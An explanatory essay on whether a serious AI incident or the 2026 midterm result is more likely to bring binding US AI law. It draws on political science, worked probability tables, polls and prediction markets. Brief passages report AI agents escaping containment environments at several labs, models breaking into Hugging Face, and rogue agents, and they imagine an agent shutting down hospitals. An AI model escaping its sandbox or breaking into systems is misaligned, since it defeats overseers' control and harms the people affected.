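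Tan's result also depends on AGI being equally safe whoever deploys it and whenever they do. If holding back instead eased the pressure on a rival, the rival might take more time and raise the chance of safety from 80% to 90%. With a disaster counted as a loss of 100, the expected loss would then be 10 from coming second and still 13 from going first, so waiting would be better. The opposite belief is dangerous, because a player who thinks the rival's system would be only 70% safe would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It means that a warning shot could speed up a developer convinced that it is more careful than its competitors.

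The assumption that both sides suffer equally makes sense for human extinction, but less so for a smaller accident. If an American company's agent shut down American hospitals, the company would face lawsuits and lose customers, while its rivals might gain business. Those losses would not cancel out, so an accident like this would make going first look riskier to the company responsible. The winner also may not take everything, since AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another without driving their rivals out of business, although Tan expects AGI to be different.

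Tan thinks warning shots could work if they led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making a developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's model the ideal deposit is twice *D*, which nobody could pay if *D* represented global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage haste. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with a disaster of 100, that share would have to be about 49%.

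Binding limits could therefore slow a race that fear alone would not slow. A law passed by Congress could apply to all the American companies racing one another. But Congress could not impose limits on Chinese companies, and after an accident, opponents of regulation would probably repeat Speaker Johnson's argument that a pause would give China the lead.

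## How can the chances of an incident and an election be compared?

The chance that an AI incident leads to a binding law depends on who holds office when it happens, and a new government's chance of passing one depends partly on whether an incident has occurred. To compare the two triggers, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate how likely a law is with both an incident and a willing government, with each alone, and with neither. Political scientists have counted major laws under different governments for decades, which provides useful evidence on the effect of elections.

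### Does party control matter?

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, concluded in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that Congress passed nearly as many major laws when control was divided as when one party held both chambers and the presidency. He listed 267 major laws enacted between 1947 and 1990, drawing on journalists' reviews from the time and later judgements by policy specialists. Congress passed an average of 12.8 per two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government.

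Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, argued that he had missed an effect by combining two lists of laws that showed different patterns. Laws that people saw as landmarks at the time were about 30% rarer under divided government, while laws that only later specialists rated as landmarks were more common. They think the first list is the better guide to congressional politics. They also sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period by importance, and found that divided government had no real effect on the number of important laws that fell short of landmarks and slightly increased the number of trivial ones.

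The findings of a study going back to the first Congress fall between the two sides. One of the researchers told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that divided government matters at the margin but explains little of the variation in how much legislation Congress passes.

If the pattern in Howell and colleagues' data still holds, the divided government that begins in January 2027 will be a bigger obstacle to a licensing system for frontier models than to a simple duty to report incidents. But these studies count laws on all subjects together. They imply that a move from unified Republican to divided control should make landmark laws rarer, yet the incoming leaders of Congress want an AI law more than the outgoing ones did.

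### The votes that decide

Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), offers a reason why party control matters less than people expect. The decisive vote on a bill is seldom the one that completes a simple majority. It is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his model as a sequence of moves:

1. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves existing policy alone.
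2. The senator whose vote would complete a three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, Congress can still pass the bill with two-thirds of each chamber.

If the hundred senators were lined up from the most supportive of a bill to the most opposed, the sixtieth would decide whether it gets past a filibuster, and the sixty-seventh whether the Senate can override a veto. Few party majorities are that large, so deadlock is common even under unified government, and the coalitions that do pass laws usually include both parties.

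In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the midterms that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

An election changes which senator casts the deciding sixtieth vote, while a crisis can change what the same senator wants. Suppose that AI policy runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), with existing law at 1 and a bill at 5. In the model, senators back whichever is closer to their own view, so those above 3 support the bill. If the sixtieth senator is at 2.5, the bill fails. If an incident moves this senator to 3.5, it passes. The sponsors could also win this senator's vote without an incident or an election by weakening the bill to 3.5, which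 lowers the dividing line to 2.25. The sponsors of the 2022 gun law used both a shock and a weaker bill.

The bank rescue of 2008, which gained 58 House votes in four days, shows how fast members can change their votes. However, the model puts every dispute on a single scale, and AI bills involve more than one. A senator may want strict rules and still vote against a bill that sets them because it would override state law.

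### Three positions

Some people think only an incident will bring binding limits. Stuart Russell expects world leaders to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He told NDTV that nearly all the leading AI companies' chief executives have admitted the risk is enormous, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. If even they feel unable to slow down, it is natural to expect that limits will require a shock.

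Solender argues more generally that the parties in Congress now cooperate most often in response to crises. The examples are three laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, passed in 2021 and 2022 after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. But those laws also followed the 2020 elections, which gave Democrats the presidency and the Senate, so they are about as strong as evidence that elections lead to legislation.

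The incidents of 2026 produced no federal law, but Russell could fairly reply that none of them resembled Chernobyl. People who hold this view could give the same reply after any incident that produces no law. Unless they say in advance how large an incident has to be, no such incident can count against their view.

Hashim gives the fullest case for elections. Hashim expects the November result to determine what happens to AI, but does not think the issue swayed many votes. With large majorities, Democrats have less need to compromise, and Republicans who have just lost badly may be more willing to defy Trump. Political groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, so members of Congress have less reason to fear them. Hashim predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

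Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation. Londono expects the threat of a veto to force them towards lighter rules, and welcomes that. They therefore disagree mostly about what Trump would sign. Hashim thinks Trump might blame his advisers for the defeat and change course, that companies will soften their opposition, and that AI's risks will keep becoming more prominent. How prominent the risks become depends partly on incidents, so the case for elections does too.

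The third position is that each trigger needs the other. It follows from Kingdon's theory, in which a problem, a proposal and political willingness have to coincide, and the Dodd-Frank Act is its best example. Leicht comes close to this view in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, accepting that shocks can open policy windows but arguing that most groups hoping for one have not worked out what it would look like, and so have not prepared to use it.

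This position is too strong if taken literally, because Congress passed the PATRIOT Act without a change of government and California passed SB 53 without a disaster. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that an incident and a willing government each make the other more likely to produce a law.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that over two years there is a 40% chance of a serious AI incident and a 50% chance of a willing government, meaning that the president and the leaders of Congress want a binding AI law before any incident happens. Assume for now that the two are independent. All the figures are made up, including the chances of a law in the third column.

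| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a binding law in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and willing government | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Incident only | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Willing government only | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Neither | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 17.6% |

The overall chance of a law is 17.6%. About 80% of the laws follow an incident (14.0 / 17.6), 74% pass under a willing government (13.0 / 17.6), and 57% have both. Because these groups overlap, someone who believes in incidents and someone who believes in elections could cite many of the same laws as support.

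It is more informative to ask how many laws would have failed without an incident, and how many without a willing government. In the example, a willing government passes a law 50% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time without one. If every law that could pass in calm times would also pass after an incident, then four-fifths of the laws passed by a willing government after an incident needed the incident. By the same reasoning, three-fifths of them needed the willing government. Across all the laws in the example, 66% needed the incident and 48% needed the willing government. These shares add up to more than 100% because some laws needed both, so there may be no single answer to which one is the trigger.

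Changing one input at a time shows which estimates matter most.

| Change | Chance of a law | Share after an incident | Share under a willing government | Share with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 80% | 74% | 57% |
| Incident 80% likely, up from 40% | 29.2% | 96% | 72% | 68% |
| Willing government 20% likely, down from 50% | 12.6% | 83% | 41% | 32% |
| Willing government without an incident passes a law 30% of the time, up from 10% | 23.6% | 59% | 81% | 42% |

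The last row matters most to the disagreement between Russell and Hashim. If willing governments can pass a law in calm times, most laws will come from them whether or not anything has gone wrong. In this example, the order of the two shares reverses once the chance that a willing government passes a law in calm times rises above about 13%, slightly more than the 10% assumed at the start. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so any confident ranking of the two triggers depends on a guess.

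The example also treats willingness as all or nothing. From January 2027, congressional leaders will mostly want an AI law, but the president has called the danger a hoax, so the United States will be somewhere between the first and second rows of the first table.

### Why the two are not independent

Incidents influence elections and candidates. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported two months before the vote that members of both parties were putting forward proposals as worry grew about developers losing control of their models. A much worse incident could also change who wins, as the financial crisis may have done in 2008.

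Governments in turn affect how often incidents happen. A government that requires good tests may prevent some, while one that rushes AI into its armed forces may cause others. Governments also affect how many incidents the public hears about. In August 2026, LawAI (2026) and the think tank CSIS held an event on a run of containment failures, in which AI agents had escaped the environments meant to hold them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had disclosed such failures within weeks of one another. Once New York's reporting duty starts in January, reported incidents could rise even if AI systems became no more dangerous.

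This link makes it even harder to attribute a law to one trigger. Suppose a willing government is 70% likely after an incident and 37% likely otherwise, which keeps the overall chance of a willing government at about 50%. In the worked example, the chance of a law rises only from 17.6% to 19.4%, but the share of laws passed with both an incident and a willing government rises from 57% to 72%.

### What the polls measure

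Most Americans wanted more AI regulation before the incidents of 2026. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Overall support for more regulation had risen by only six points since December 2025, even though rogue agents and frightened employees had been in the news for months. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency.

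Other polls with different questions found similar majorities. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 76% of the 2,980 people in a nationally representative October survey said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing "too fast". In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" probably increased support.

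None of these results shows how people would feel about a licence requirement that delayed a product they wanted, and they show little about how voters would treat a member of Congress who opposed one. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but that it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. In 2013 the Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers, although about 90% of the public supported them.

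### What the forecasts measure

Several forecasting sites have asked whether the United States will regulate AI by the end of 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* collects forecasts, and Manifold runs a play-money market on the same question. Traders bet real money on Polymarket, as Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* records, and on Kalshi, whose prices appear in ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*

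| Site | What would count | Chance | Date and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A statute or executive order with a new safety requirement for any private AI developer or deployer | 21% | Late June 2026 or after; 820 forecasters |
| Manifold | The same | 26% | Undated |
| Polymarket | A law that bans certain AI systems or restricts their training or use | 23% | Undated; 597 traders, about $96,000 traded |
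| Kalshi | A similar law, or one that restricts foreign AI products or sales abroad | 17% | Early June 2026; about $7,100 traded |

The percentages are close, but they measure different things. A new executive order could count under Metaculus's rules but not under Kalshi's. Under the Kalshi rules, which Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces, a ban on Chinese chatbots would count even if it placed no limit on an American developer, while a law that only required audits and safety frameworks probably would not count.

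The real-money markets are also thin. Orrery's *The market moved* shows the Polymarket price falling seven points in a day, to 23 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, with a listed volume of about $150. One trader with a small sum could have caused the drop.

All four questions end on 31 December 2026, so they do not cover the new Congress. Pessimists have the better record on short deadlines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Congress would pass substantive AI regulation before January 2026, and Congress did not. In early 2025, 24 American experts rated eleven kinds of measures against AI catastrophes for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, which judged comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term. The experts became more sceptical over three rounds, but they answered before the 2026 incidents and before Democrats won Congress.

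Hashim's forecast covers 2027 and is specific enough to test. If Congress has passed no strong bill by summer 2027 and there has been no major incident, that would be evidence against the view that the election was enough. If a bill passes in the weeks after a disaster, both sides will claim that it supports their view.

### Two calendars

The dates of federal elections are known years ahead, but the results are not. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. The next federal general election is on 7 November 2028, and its winners take office the following January. The Congress elected in 2026 will therefore pass any federal AI law enacted in 2027 or 2028, with Trump as president unless he leaves office early. Until then, any further push for limits would have to come from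 an incident, electoral pressure or ordinary bargaining.

Incidents can happen at any time, and one that happens at a bad time may not lead to a law. The alarm of 2026 peaked in September, just before Congress left to campaign. By then, Everett and Gold already thought it was essentially too late to pass a law before the midterms. If the same incidents had happened in February, Congress would have had months for hearings and votes.

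AI systems also change a great deal between elections. In April 2026 Anthropic considered one model too dangerous to release, and in June it put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. Analysts expect companies to keep spending heavily on AI in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The Congress elected in November 2026 will have to deal with models that nobody had seen at the time of the vote.

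More capable models might make serious incidents more likely, or better safeguards might make them rarer. The worked example's 40% chance over two years corresponds to a steady 2.1% chance each month. If the monthly chance doubled in the second year, the two-year total would be about 54%. The extra risk would come in 2028, when Congress will again leave early to campaign.
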